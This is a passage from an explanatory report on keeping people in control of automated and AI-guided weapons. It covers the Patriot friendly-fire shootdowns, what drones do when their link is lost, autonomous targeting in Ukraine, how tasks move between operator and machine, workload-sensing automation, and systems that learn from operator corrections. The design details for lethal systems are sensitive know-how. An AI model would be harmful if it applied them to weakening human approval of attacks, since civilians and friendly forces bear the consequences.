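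After this accident, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, Patriot missiles still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary, in which one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. The mistaken reports made each other seem more reliable, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

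In Hawley's account, the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

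The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, and the public evidence does not settle the question. Hawley studied the accidents for the Army, but he published this version 14 years later, and it does not entirely fit his earlier report. That report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), said that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The physicist Theodore Postol also proposed that overlapping radars could create false tracks, but he presented this as a guess in the title of his paper, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*.

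If Hawley's later version is right, the standby arrangement added a human step, but the officer could not predict its result because an order to prepare worked as an order to fire. He could still have aborted the missile after launch, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had acted as they had been trained to. The Washington Post reported that Central Command decided against any disciplinary action, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that Central Command's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures.

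The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software were suited to heavy missile attacks, not to a war with only nine ballistic-missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms for every nine real missiles. The board's criticism of the displays supports part of the usual account, though its public summary does not describe any particular screen as confusing.

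Training had not prepared crews for such a ratio. In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, while some of the skills needed for situation awareness had declined. Hawley's 2007 report describes operational tests that had already revealed classification errors, but this information did not reach the training courses. Army investigators criticised "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

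Hawley draws a stronger conclusion than the official inquiries. He argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the crew has a veto. The automatic mode also gave operators too few chances to influence an engagement. He wants crews to use hard cases to learn when they can trust the system, and he accepts high automation against mass missile attacks. But he doubts that even well-trained people can reliably supervise such systems, partly because human vigilance is limited.

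This makes the Defense Science Board's main remedy, more operator involvement and control, seem incomplete. Another manual control would not have given the crew that shot down the Tornado the missing codes or a wider view of the airspace. The two accidents show that operators can have a formal chance to stop a weapon while working with poor information and under strong pressure to fire. They cannot establish how often a better-equipped crew would have intervened correctly.

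### When the link is lost

An intervention also fails if the link breaks. The designer must therefore decide in advance what the weapon will do when it receives no signal:

- Returning to base ends the search for targets. But the weapon needs a way to navigate that still works under jamming, and it may carry live explosives back over friendly forces.
- Holding its position keeps the decision open in case the link recovers. A drone can circle only until its fuel runs low, so it needs another rule for that moment, and most missiles cannot hold at all.
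- Aborting the attack, by turning away and disarming or self-destructing, prevents an unsupervised strike. It can still hurt people if the weapon comes down in the wrong place.
- Continuing the mission leaves only the limits set before use. If the weapon may finish just the attack that a person has already approved, that person has at least chosen the target. If it may also look for new targets, it has become an autonomous weapon for the rest of its flight.

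The weapon also needs time to detect that the link has failed. Suppose the patrol drone's link breaks 30 seconds after the alert, one second before the operator sends the recall. If the drone waits for ten seconds of silence and then takes three seconds to break off, it finishes at 43 seconds, after the last abort point at 40. With a five-second wait, it would finish at 38 seconds. But a shorter wait makes the drone abandon more attacks because of brief interruptions.

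The link between an operator and a drone may fail in only one direction, so the operator might still see the drone's video and assume a recall has gone through when the drone has received nothing. The console therefore has to display a confirmation from the drone, and the operator has to know what the drone will do if none comes.

Operators can also lose the information they need while keeping full control of the weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could fire but had a poor connection to the rest of the air-defence network. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet on a night when Link 16, a network for sharing tactical information, failed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the confusion began earlier, when an air-defence briefing did not reach every unit involved, so the outage alone does not explain the mistake.

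Jamming gives militaries a reason to choose the "continue" rule. An enemy who knows that a drone returns home when it loses its link can defeat it without shooting it down. But a drone can resist jamming without autonomous targeting, as Outlook India points out. It can use its cameras to navigate without a radio link and still need a person's approval before it attacks.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

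Both sides in the war in Ukraine use software to help drones complete the last part of an attack. In one widely used form, the operator chooses the target, and the drone then locks on and guides itself, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes a new generation of interceptor drones similarly. A person still selects the target, but if jamming cuts the link after lock-on, that selection is the last point at which the operator can abort the attack.

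In the Zaporizhzhia strike, onboard software apparently chose the final target. Meduza lists the evidence for this from Ukrainian officials and specialists. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and a group of about six flew without transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in them. Officials said the computer from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so specialists could examine its stored terrain images and the code for the kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

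Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna does not prove autonomous target selection, because a drone can also follow a programmed route to a fixed point. The target-recognition code is much better evidence of autonomy, but only the Ukrainian specialists' account of it is public. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in their photographs were its own. The New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

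It is also unclear how much the software's choice of target contributed to the deaths. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, before reaching the object it had apparently selected. A remotely piloted drone could have crashed in the same way. But if the drone in this attack had no antenna, nobody could have redirected it, even with enough time.

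Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, described this as the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita adds that this depends on the findings being confirmed. The claim does not cover deaths of soldiers or attacks by Ukrainian weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, made a similar claim about 2024 to the New York Times. His account gives the report more weight but does not independently confirm it.

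Fedorov also acknowledged more recent Ukrainian tests of autonomous targeting against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) argues that the V2U, an attack drone Russia has used since 2025, selects its own targets. Part of her evidence is how the drones behave in battle. This is weaker evidence than recovered code because an observer on the ground cannot easily tell whether a drone chose its target or received it before launch.

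### More targets than people can review

Software can also overload the people who approve targets. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers does not fire weapons. People still validate its targets, but the article warns that exhausted staff may end up "rubber-stamping" them.

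The weekly total does not show that this has happened. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 checks take 100 hours, which one workstation staffed around the clock could handle in a week. At ten minutes each, they take 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 people. Whether the review is real therefore depends on how many reviewers there are, how long a proper check takes and how unevenly the targets arrive.

The Cipher Brief also states that rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza. According to Outlook India, the Israeli military says its analysts identify targets and authorised officers approve them. Both statements can be true, because an officer can formally approve a target without examining it. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how often they refused approval would be better evidence than a description of the procedure.

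The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as a drone that destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. This is plausible when the targets are uncrewed and about to hit a city. But if an interceptor acts within fractions of a second, a supervisor cannot stop a mistaken attack once it begins. The supervisor can still switch the interceptors off when a friendly aircraft enters the area, provided that someone reports the aircraft in time.

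## Shifting tasks between operator and machine during a mission

An overloaded supervisor could hand part of the work to software and take it back when there is more time. Designers call this dynamic task allocation. The division of work must be adjustable because a routine task may stop being routine, for example when a school bus pulls up beside a vehicle that a patrol drone is tracking.

Such an arrangement works as a rule with inputs, a decision and a handover. The inputs describe the situation, the moral weight of the decision and how busy the operator is. The decision assigns the task to the operator or to the machine. In the handover, the new performer receives the necessary information, accepts the task and begins. A rule for the patrol drone might read:

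1. If the camera detects people within 100 metres of a vehicle, the operator identifies the vehicle. Otherwise the software does.
2. If the operator is already working on another vehicle, the drone circles and waits.
3. The software keeps tracking the vehicle until the operator has opened the picture and pressed "accept".

Without the second line, the operator could receive two urgent tasks at once, and without the third, the software might stop controlling the vehicle before the operator had taken over.

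Task allocation can depend on more than distance and workload. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that the roles of people and AI in military command should depend on how complex the task is, how much time there is and how certain the information is. They advise against fixing roles in advance based on what people and machines are supposedly good at. The originators of coactive design pointed out that even a well-chosen allocation rarely separates operator and machine completely. For example, an operator who takes over identification still depends on the drone's camera.

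Tasks can shift when the operator chooses, when an event occurs, or when a system infers from the operator's body or behaviour that he or she is overloaded.

### Delegating by calling a play

In American football, a quarterback calls a play by name, and the other players know their parts and adjust the details as they go. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that people could delegate work to machines in the same way. A play for machines is a named template for a piece of work. The software stores it as a hierarchy of tasks, and the operator has learned what it contains.

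With a play called "inspect vehicle", the patrol drone's operator would proceed like this:

1. The operator calls the play and marks a vehicle.
2. The operator adds as many or as few conditions as he or she likes, such as "approach from the north" or "stay above 200 metres".
3. Planning software fills in the remaining details and reports any condition that the drone cannot meet.
4. The drone carries out the plan. The operator can change it, cancel it or take over one part of it, such as aiming the camera.

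The operator therefore chooses how much to delegate each time. Miller and Parasuraman recognised that detailed instructions take effort, while brief ones leave more to the software and make the result harder to predict. In early tests with a simulated game of capture-the-flag, people who could mix automated plays with manual commands generally did better than those limited to one or the other.

DARPA tried a similar idea outdoors in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. The last field trial took place at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues reported in 2025 that a single trained commander had supervised a swarm of more than 100 vehicles. The commander selected plays and made small adjustments, since steering each vehicle individually would have been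 impossible.

This is good evidence that plays let one person direct many machines, but much weaker evidence about weapons, because sending 100 robots to search a group of buildings does not require the commander to judge 100 possible targets. It is also consistent with the fan-out estimate, since plays raise the number of machines per operator by reducing how often each machine needs attention. Designers would least want to reduce the attention operators give to decisions to attack.

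A play can also include a decision that the operator does not notice making. If "clear the road" includes attacking any vehicle that matches the target profile, the operator who calls it has approved attacks on vehicles that nobody has seen yet. Designers could avoid this by ending every play before the machine releases a weapon, so that each attack needs a separate approval. They could also give plays an expiry time, since an operator who called "clear the road" at dawn may not remember at noon that it is still running.

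### Handing over when a moral issue appears

Operators cannot call a play for a problem they have not noticed, so some allocation rules change the division of work when a particular event occurs. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO (2023), concentrates on events that raise a moral issue. It defines a moral decision broadly as one that affects human values, including physical safety, privacy and freedom. Doing nothing, or leaving the matter to someone else, can also be a moral decision.

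They describe the options as team design patterns, reusable outlines of who does what and when the work changes hands. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, had proposed such patterns as a common language for engineers, ethicists and others who discuss moral decisions by machines. The 2023 chapter sets out ten:

| Pattern | Arrangement |
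|---|---|
| 1 | The machine does a task that involves no moral decision |
| 2 | A person makes a moral decision alone |
| 3 | A person makes a moral decision with the machine's help, such as an estimate of collateral damage |
| 4 | The machine works while a person watches for moral issues |
| 5 | The machine works until the person notices a moral issue and takes over |
| 6 | A person makes the moral decisions before the mission, and the machine carries them out |
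| 7 | Several people share the decisions made before the mission |
| 8 | A person decides before the mission and keeps control until the machine carries the decision out |
| 9 | The machine makes moral decisions itself, using a computer model of morality |
| 10 | The machine detects a moral issue and passes the decision to a person |

Their example is an unarmed surveillance drone that flies low over an area and comes across civilians. Flying low allows a thorough inspection, but flying higher would better respect the civilians' privacy. Under pattern 5, the human supervisor notices the civilians and chooses the height. Under pattern 6, the drone follows a rule, set by a person before take-off, that it must not fly low over civilians.

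Deciding before a mission allows more time for thought but can't take into account information that arrives later. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. This is sensible for setting a surveillance drone's altitude but riskier for attacking a target whose legal status can change in minutes, because the operator may have to remake the whole decision in real time.

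Eight soldiers also tried out a human–robot team in virtual reality. They walked on a treadmill through a fictional town after an explosion, accompanied by an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. Several considered human control important but did not want to achieve it by approving many of the robot's actions. Participants felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing.

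These complaints conflict, since keeping an operator informed about a hidden robot also takes up the operator's attention. The trial did not compare patterns, so it cannot show which one resolves the conflict. It does reveal a weakness in pattern 5, which works only if the operator is watching at the right moment. Pattern 10 avoids this weakness by having the machine alert the operator.

### Dividing patients in a simulated pandemic

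The same research group tested some of these arrangements in medicine. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports a November 2020 study in which seven health professionals worked through a computer simulation of a hospital during a pandemic. They had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients who waited got worse.

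Each professional first handled 16 patients alone, then worked with software in three arrangements, always in the same order:

- **Advice:** the software recommended a treatment, and the person decided.
- **Divided work:** the software kept the routine patients and assigned the morally difficult ones to the person, who could change the allocation.
- **Supervised autonomy:** the software decided about every patient, following preferences that the person had given in a questionnaire. The person could watch but not intervene.

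The software could explain its advice, allocation or decisions. The researchers asked the professionals to think aloud while they worked, gave them questionnaires and interviewed them about control, responsibility and the explanations.

Three of the seven liked the advice arrangement best, and two more wanted to combine it with divided work. They felt in control when the software only advised them and left them the final decision, but many changed their minds when the advice differed from their own opinion. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from the pooled choices of ten people with no medical expertise. A student thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, found a similar weakness in a triage task, where people given unexplained advice by biased software did not correct for the bias.

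Dividing the work with the software was meant to relieve the professionals, and they did find it faster. But five of the six who tried it (the seventh missed this round because of a technical fault) had trouble keeping an overview. They felt they had to watch the software's patients as well as their own, because each bed it filled was one they could no longer use. The same problem would arise with weapons that draw on a shared resource. If software fires interceptors at the easy targets, the operator may have none left for the difficult one.

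All seven participants liked being able to overrule the allocation, though some left patients with the software because reading its explanations took too long. Their sense of responsibility for the patients fell slightly, from about 4.6 on a five-point scale when the software advised them to about 4.2 when they divided the work with it. All seven disliked the autonomous arrangement. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients.

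The study had few participants and tested the arrangements in a fixed order, so its results cannot separate the effect of an arrangement from that of practice or fatigue. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 21 people from outside medicine and put the three arrangements in random order. In their version of divided work, the person assigned some of the patients to the software. A medical expert had judged beforehand which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines.

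Compliance with the guidelines was highest when the person and the software divided the patients, followed by the advice arrangement. It was lowest when the person worked alone or left everything to the software, with no significant difference between those two. Only 54% of all decisions complied, so the guidelines were hard to follow. More simulated patients survived with advice or divided work than in the other arrangements. Yet people's ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between arrangements, so an operator's feeling of control may be a poor indicator of how well the team is doing.

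Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to program people's values into the software, with poor results. They scored each decision from −1 (against the person's stated values) to +1 (in line with them). The averages were close to zero in every condition, even when the software used those values to make the decisions. They suspect that the questionnaire was a poor way to find out what people valued. Patterns 6 and 9 could have the same problem, because both depend on someone stating in advance what they would want in a situation they have not yet met.

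*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a related experiment in simulated firefighting, in which 72 people worked with a more and a less autonomous version of software that allocated moral decisions. Their moral trust in the software, agreement with it and control were all higher with the less autonomous version. None of these experiments involved an enemy or a weapon. Together they suggest that sharing work can improve decisions, but that people find it tiring to supervise the tasks they have handed over.

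### Reading the operator's workload

The operators in these experiments could have told the software that they were overloaded, but someone who is overloaded may be too busy to report it. Adaptive automation tries to detect the problem from the operator's body or behaviour and adjust the work in response:

1. Sensors record signals such as eye movements, heart rhythm or the electrical activity of the brain.
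2. Software filters out disturbances, such as those from head movements, and summarises the last few seconds.
3. A model trained on earlier recordings turns the summary into an estimate of workload.
4. A rule compares the estimate with a threshold and changes the display or the automation, for example by hiding minor alerts or taking over the tracking of a vehicle.
5. The change affects the operator's workload and therefore the signals, and the cycle begins again.

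One early measure came from Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA, who in 1995 tested several ways of switching a task between manual and automatic control according to brain activity. The best of them was

engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

where each name stands for the strength of brain activity in one band of frequencies. Beta activity tends to increase when people are alert, and alpha and theta activity when they are relaxed or drowsy.

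In 2003, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory recorded brain, eye, heart and breathing signals from seven people doing simulated flying tasks. From these signals, a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples, correctly recognised rest 85% of the time, easy work 82% of the time and hard work 86% of the time. Four years later, Wilson and Russell used such estimates to decide when to help people supervising simulated drones. Performance improved more than when help came at random, and most when the researchers set the trigger for help separately for each person.

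An accuracy of about 85%, though impressive for a laboratory measure, would cause problems in a weapon, because a system that took a reading every ten seconds would make roughly one mistake a minute. Averaging several readings would remove some of the mistakes but take longer. If the system needed 30 seconds to establish that the drone operator in the earlier example was overloaded, only 10 of the 40 seconds before the last abort point would remain.

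The loop can also become unstable. Suppose the workload estimate runs from 0 to 100, and the system takes over tracking whenever the estimate exceeds 70. When the estimate reaches 75, the system takes over and the estimate falls to 60. Because 60 is below the threshold, the system gives the task back, the estimate returns to 75, and the system takes over again. The operator repeatedly starts and stops tracking the vehicle, which is worse than tracking it continuously or not at all.

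Two thresholds solve this. The system takes over tracking when the workload estimate rises above 70 and returns it only when the estimate falls below 50. Between those values, it makes no change. If the operator's other work eases and the estimate drops to 49, returning tracking raises it to 64, which is still below 70. The gap between the thresholds must be at least as large as the workload of the task being transferred. Noisy readings require a larger gap or a minimum time between switches. The disadvantage is that the operator may not get the task back until some time after they could handle it again.

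Most of this evidence comes from simulators. Puscas describes air-traffic studies that used eye movements to measure how cluttered weather displays affect workload. The OFFSET findings of 2025 are among the best recent field evidence. In the final exercise, an algorithm estimated the swarm commander's workload from worn sensors. The estimate frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

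The sensors can therefore work outdoors, in wind and heat. The trial measured workload but did not show that changing the automation in response would have helped. Given the commander's success, a switch at every crossing might even have been an unwelcome interruption.

Ming Hou, one of the experts Puscas interviewed, proposes that the system also verify that the operator's inputs are consistent and unaffected by stress. For example, if an operator rejected three lorries as targets and then approved a similar one within seconds, the console could request confirmation. Hou and others describe this as a form of "trust" in the operator by the machine. Puscas takes the word to mean a verification mechanism, which leaves legal responsibility with people.

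Stress is normal in combat, however, and an inconsistent answer may be the correct one. The operator may have seen a weapon on the fourth lorry, or may have realised that the earlier answers were wrong. A check that could block inputs would also give the machine a veto over the person meant to control it. The risk would be much smaller if the check could delay an approval but never a recall, because delaying a recall by mistake can lead to deaths, while delaying an approval usually means a missed opportunity.

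### Who may authorise the switch

A 2015 US Air Force report, cited by Puscas, proposed "flexible autonomy", in which control can shift between people and machines. A person can choose to make the change, or the system can make it when built-in criteria are met, such as a lost connection or too little time for a human decision. In an attack, criteria like these would give the weapon the most freedom when its operator knew the least about what was happening.

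Workload triggers have the same flaw if they hand the machine the choice of targets, because an overloaded operator is in a poor position to supervise a weapon that has just gained that authority. The patrol drone could reasonably take over camera tracking without permission, but not the approval of attacks.

Moving decisions from the machine to the operator can also cause problems. Software that refers every doubtful case to the operator can create the overload it was supposed to prevent, so the designer has to decide what happens to cases in the queue. When there is no time to wait, as with an incoming missile, a commander would have to authorise the switch to automatic fire beforehand and specify when it ends. The triage study also suggests that a right to overrule an allocation is little use when people have no time to examine it.

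### Whether the person is ready to take over

Research on automated cars shows most clearly how handovers fail. Frank Flemisch and colleagues identified an "unsafe valley" between partly and highly automated driving. According to Puscas's summary of their preliminary studies, crashes happened when drivers believed the car was doing more than it was. Flemisch's group attributed the danger to certain combinations of automation levels and the transitions between them, not to high automation in itself.

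Drivers also differ greatly in how long they need. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The quickest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest almost 26. A system designed for the average driver would have handed the car to some people long before they were ready. The patrol drone's operator, who has to understand a distant scene through a screen and then make a judgement about people's lives, might need even longer.

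If the handover comes too late, the operator may get the blame for a decision that nobody could have made properly. Madeleine Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues use her idea to argue that a person given a moral task is in control only if they also have enough time and an adequate understanding of the situation.

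Pressing "accept" does not show that the operator understands the task being handed over. Army commanders have a better way to check their subordinates' understanding, the confirmation briefing. Madison and colleagues describe how subordinates restate the mission and their tasks so that the commander can correct misunderstandings before the operation begins. Designers could adapt this for a console by requiring the operator to mark the vehicle and any people near it before taking over an identification. This would take several seconds, so it suits a circling drone better than a missile already in flight. The drone would have to remain in a state that harms nobody until the operator had passed the check.

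### The judgement inside the trigger

A machine that decides when to consult a person may already have made the moral judgement. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that recognising a moral issue requires a less sophisticated model of human values than resolving one. Software can detect that two patients need the last bed without being able to decide who should get it. This is true of simple cases, but their own software shows how easily recognising an issue can become part of resolving it.

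That software gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each social preference the person had expressed about age, profession, gender or family. A patient with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care. If two patients had the same score and only one bed was free, the software left the choice to the person.

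Suppose a parent and a childless patient both have severe symptoms and qualify for the last bed, and the person has said in the questionnaire only that parents should have priority. The parent scores 3.25 and the childless patient 2.75. A person was supposed to resolve this kind of dilemma, but the scores are no longer equal, so the rule for ties does not apply. The software keeps the case and decides it from a general preference, before anyone looks at the two patients.

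One could reply that the person did decide, only earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish between making a moral decision and carrying one out. A guided torpedo carries out the decision of the crew that launched it at a particular ship. It is harder to say which of the two a naval mine does when it recognises a type of ship by its sound and explodes, or an uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues see a spectrum with no clear boundary, and think the important question is how much freedom the machine has to interpret its instructions.

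The same test works for triggers. "Refer the case if you detect a person within 100 metres" leaves the software little to interpret, although the detector can still fail, whereas "Refer the case if it is morally sensitive" leaves it nearly everything to interpret.

Mistakes in the second kind of trigger are also hard to discover. Suppose the patrol drone's software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 raise a moral issue. It correctly refers 90% of those 50 to the operator and wrongly refers 10% of the rest. The operator receives 45 real cases and 95 false alarms, and may conclude that the software is overcautious, but never sees the five cases it missed. To find them, someone would have to inspect a random sample of the unreferred vehicles, and if the drone had been allowed to attack, that inspection would come too late.

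Under van Diggelen and colleagues' definition, every attack that could injure someone is a moral decision, so software cannot handle any such attack alone on the grounds that it is morally neutral. It can still use the trigger to identify which cases need a second picture, a longer look or another person's opinion. If it may attack without referring the case to a person, the people who authorised it must already have made the moral decision, and must have known enough about the likely targets to do so.

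## How a system learns from its operator's choices and corrections

People who authorise a weapon to attack without approving each target themselves need to know what it is likely to choose. This is harder if the software learns, because its choices next month may differ from what they expected when they authorised it. The patrol drone's operator contributes to such changes every time he or she approves or refuses a lorry as a target, whether or not the operator intends to teach the software.

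### Co-adaptive guidance

The operator also learns from the drone. In visual analytics, which combines automated data analysis with interactive charts, *Learning and Teaching in Co-Adaptive Guidance for Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Sperrle, Jeitler and colleagues, 2020) proposed the term "co-adaptive guidance" for user and system learning from and teaching each other over time. A longer paper, *Co-Adaptive Visual Data Analysis and Guidance Processes* (Sperrle, Jeitler and colleagues, 2021), lists what changes on each side. User and system both have a model of the data and a model of the task. The system also stores a model of the user, which includes details such as their preferences and level of expertise, and the user forms a mental model of how the system behaves and where it fails.

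Mennatallah El-Assady, who worked on both papers, was one of the experts Puscas interviewed about weapons. She described "three moving parts": the operator's mental model, the facts on the ground and the system's own model. Suppose the patrol drone's operator has learned that the software mistakes farm lorries for military ones, and so checks lorries with special care. An update then fixes this but makes the software worse at recognising buses. The harvest also ends, leaving fewer farm lorries on the road. The operator still concentrates on lorries, although buses now need more attention. To notice the change in the software, the operator would need the interface to show it.

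The 2021 paper divides learning and teaching into four "dynamics", each named after the party that adapts. "User teaching" therefore means that the system teaches the user:

| Dynamic | Who starts it | Who adapts | Example with the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| User teaching | System | Operator | The console points out a heat source that the operator has not looked at |
| System teaching | Operator | System | The operator marks a refused lorry as a farm vehicle |
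| User learning | Operator | Operator | The operator asks why the software labelled a lorry as military |
| System learning | System | System | The console displays "I need input" beside an unfamiliar vehicle |

El-Assady considers messages such as "I need input" or "I do not know" necessary for this kind of interaction. The patrol drone's software could use them to flag doubtful vehicles, instead of labelling every one "military lorry" and leaving the operator to guess how doubtful the label was.

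The 2021 paper also describes three phases that a system would pass through. At first it only observes the user. It then makes suggestions and refines its models from the responses. Finally, it automates the actions it predicts the user will take, while the user can still review them and intervene. This is reasonable for charts, but on the patrol drone the action to automate would be the operator's approval, and a drone that supplied its own approvals would be an autonomous weapon. A designer who uses this method for weapons has to decide in advance which actions the system will never automate.

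### A test with documents

*Learning Contextualized User Preferences for Co-Adaptive Guidance in Mixed-Initiative Topic Model Refinement* (Sperrle, Schäfer and colleagues, 2021) presents a working version, built for document analysis rather than weapons. The software sorts texts into a tree of topics and subtopics as they arrive, and six small programs, or "agents", suggest improvements. One suggests merging similar topics, another splitting a topic in two, and a third removing a particular kind of faulty branch. The other three suggest removing small topics, outliers or the worst topics and reinserting them elsewhere.

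Each agent always suggests the same kind of change. What it learns is when to suggest it. After every new document, the software records whether each of five measures of quality is rising, falling or flat, and what has just happened to the tree. For each pattern of this kind, the agent calculates a weight:

weight = a ÷ (a + r) − 0.5

Here, a is how often users accepted the agent's suggestions in that situation, and r is how often they rejected them. The weight runs from −0.5 (always rejected) to 0.5 (always accepted). The agent ignores weights between −0.25 and 0.25, adds up the rest, and makes a suggestion if the total is above zero.

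Suppose the current situation matches three patterns. Users accepted nine of ten suggestions in the first (weight 0.4), two of ten in the second (−0.3) and six of ten in the third (0.1). The agent drops the third pattern, adds the other two weights to get 0.1, and makes its suggestion. The real software also adjusts the weights for how common each pattern is. The agent reports its confidence as the size of the total divided by the sum of those two weights without their signs, here 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 14%. This lets the user see that the suggestion rests on conflicting evidence.

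If users ignore a suggestion instead of pressing a button, the software counts this as a rejection with half the usual weight once ten more documents have arrived. One participant in the user study ignored suggestions that did not fit his plan because he did not want to teach the agents something wrong, but under this rule, ignoring them also taught the agents.

Four people took part in that study, three from political science and one from computational linguistics. Each spent at least two hours in a session based on a 2012 debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. On average, they rated the timing and helpfulness of the suggestions between 3.75 and 4.25 out of five. They were keen to teach the agents, but two of them found it hard to judge how much the system had learned. Some who were sceptical at first soon accepted suggestions without checking them carefully.

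Three experiments then examined what the agents had learned from a topic-modelling expert who reviewed their suggestions on this debate:

- **Quality.** The software applied the learned rules automatically to two debates, and eight people ranked the results. On the first debate, which the agents had not trained on, the automatic version had an average rank of 1.1 and the untouched version 1.9. On the training debate, the average ranks of the automatic, untouched and expert-guided versions were almost equal.
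- **Agreement with people.** The same eight people looked at ten stages of the sorting and chose between merging, splitting, reinserting and doing nothing. The agents had predicted their choice in 35% of cases, where random guessing would give 25%. For the three computer scientists the figure was 56%.
- **Transfer.** The researchers compared the situations most characteristic of each agent during training with those that arose later. On the new debate, between 0% and 30% of them remained characteristic, depending on the agent. One agent could no longer make any suggestions.

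The gap between 35% and 56% is the most useful result for other fields. Sperrle and colleagues point out that a computer scientist had trained the agents. The linguists often wanted to break up a topic made of the moderator's remarks, but the computer scientists left it alone. The agents could not learn this preference because their inputs described changes in the quality measures and included nothing about the meaning of the texts.

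The groups were small, and nobody compared the method with another kind of guidance. Later work has also remained in text analysis; both applications in the dissertation *Co-Adaptive Guidance in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Sperrle-Roth, 2026) deal with documents. The experiments show that software can learn when one person is likely to accept a suggestion. This does not establish whether the person was right to accept it, which matters more for a weapon.

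### Three update rules

Operators can shape a system in ways other than accepting and rejecting its suggestions. Robotics researchers have developed three other rules that would suit a machine like the patrol drone.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced the first, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in 2011. A system trained only on an expert's performance never sees the situations that its own mistakes lead to, so one small error tends to cause others. DAgger fills the gap by collecting the expert's answers in those situations:

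1. Train the system on examples of what an expert did.
2. Let it run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what he or she would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training examples, retrain and repeat.

DAgger expands the training set D to D ∪ {(s, a\*)}, where s is a situation the system reached and a\* is the expert's action. According to *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), this reduces the growth of errors from quadratic to linear. Doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error of a pure imitator, but only doubles it with DAgger. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, the person watches and takes over when necessary. *OHP-RL* (2026) reports that this makes less work for the expert and still collects corrections where they matter most. Both versions assume that the expert's action is worth copying.

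The second rule changes what the system prefers. Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims published a version in 2012 under the name "coactive learning", which has no connection with coactive design. The system describes each option by numerical features, multiplies each feature by a weight and chooses the option with the highest total. When a person substitutes another option, the weights move towards the features of that option:

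new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the corrected choice − features of the proposed choice)

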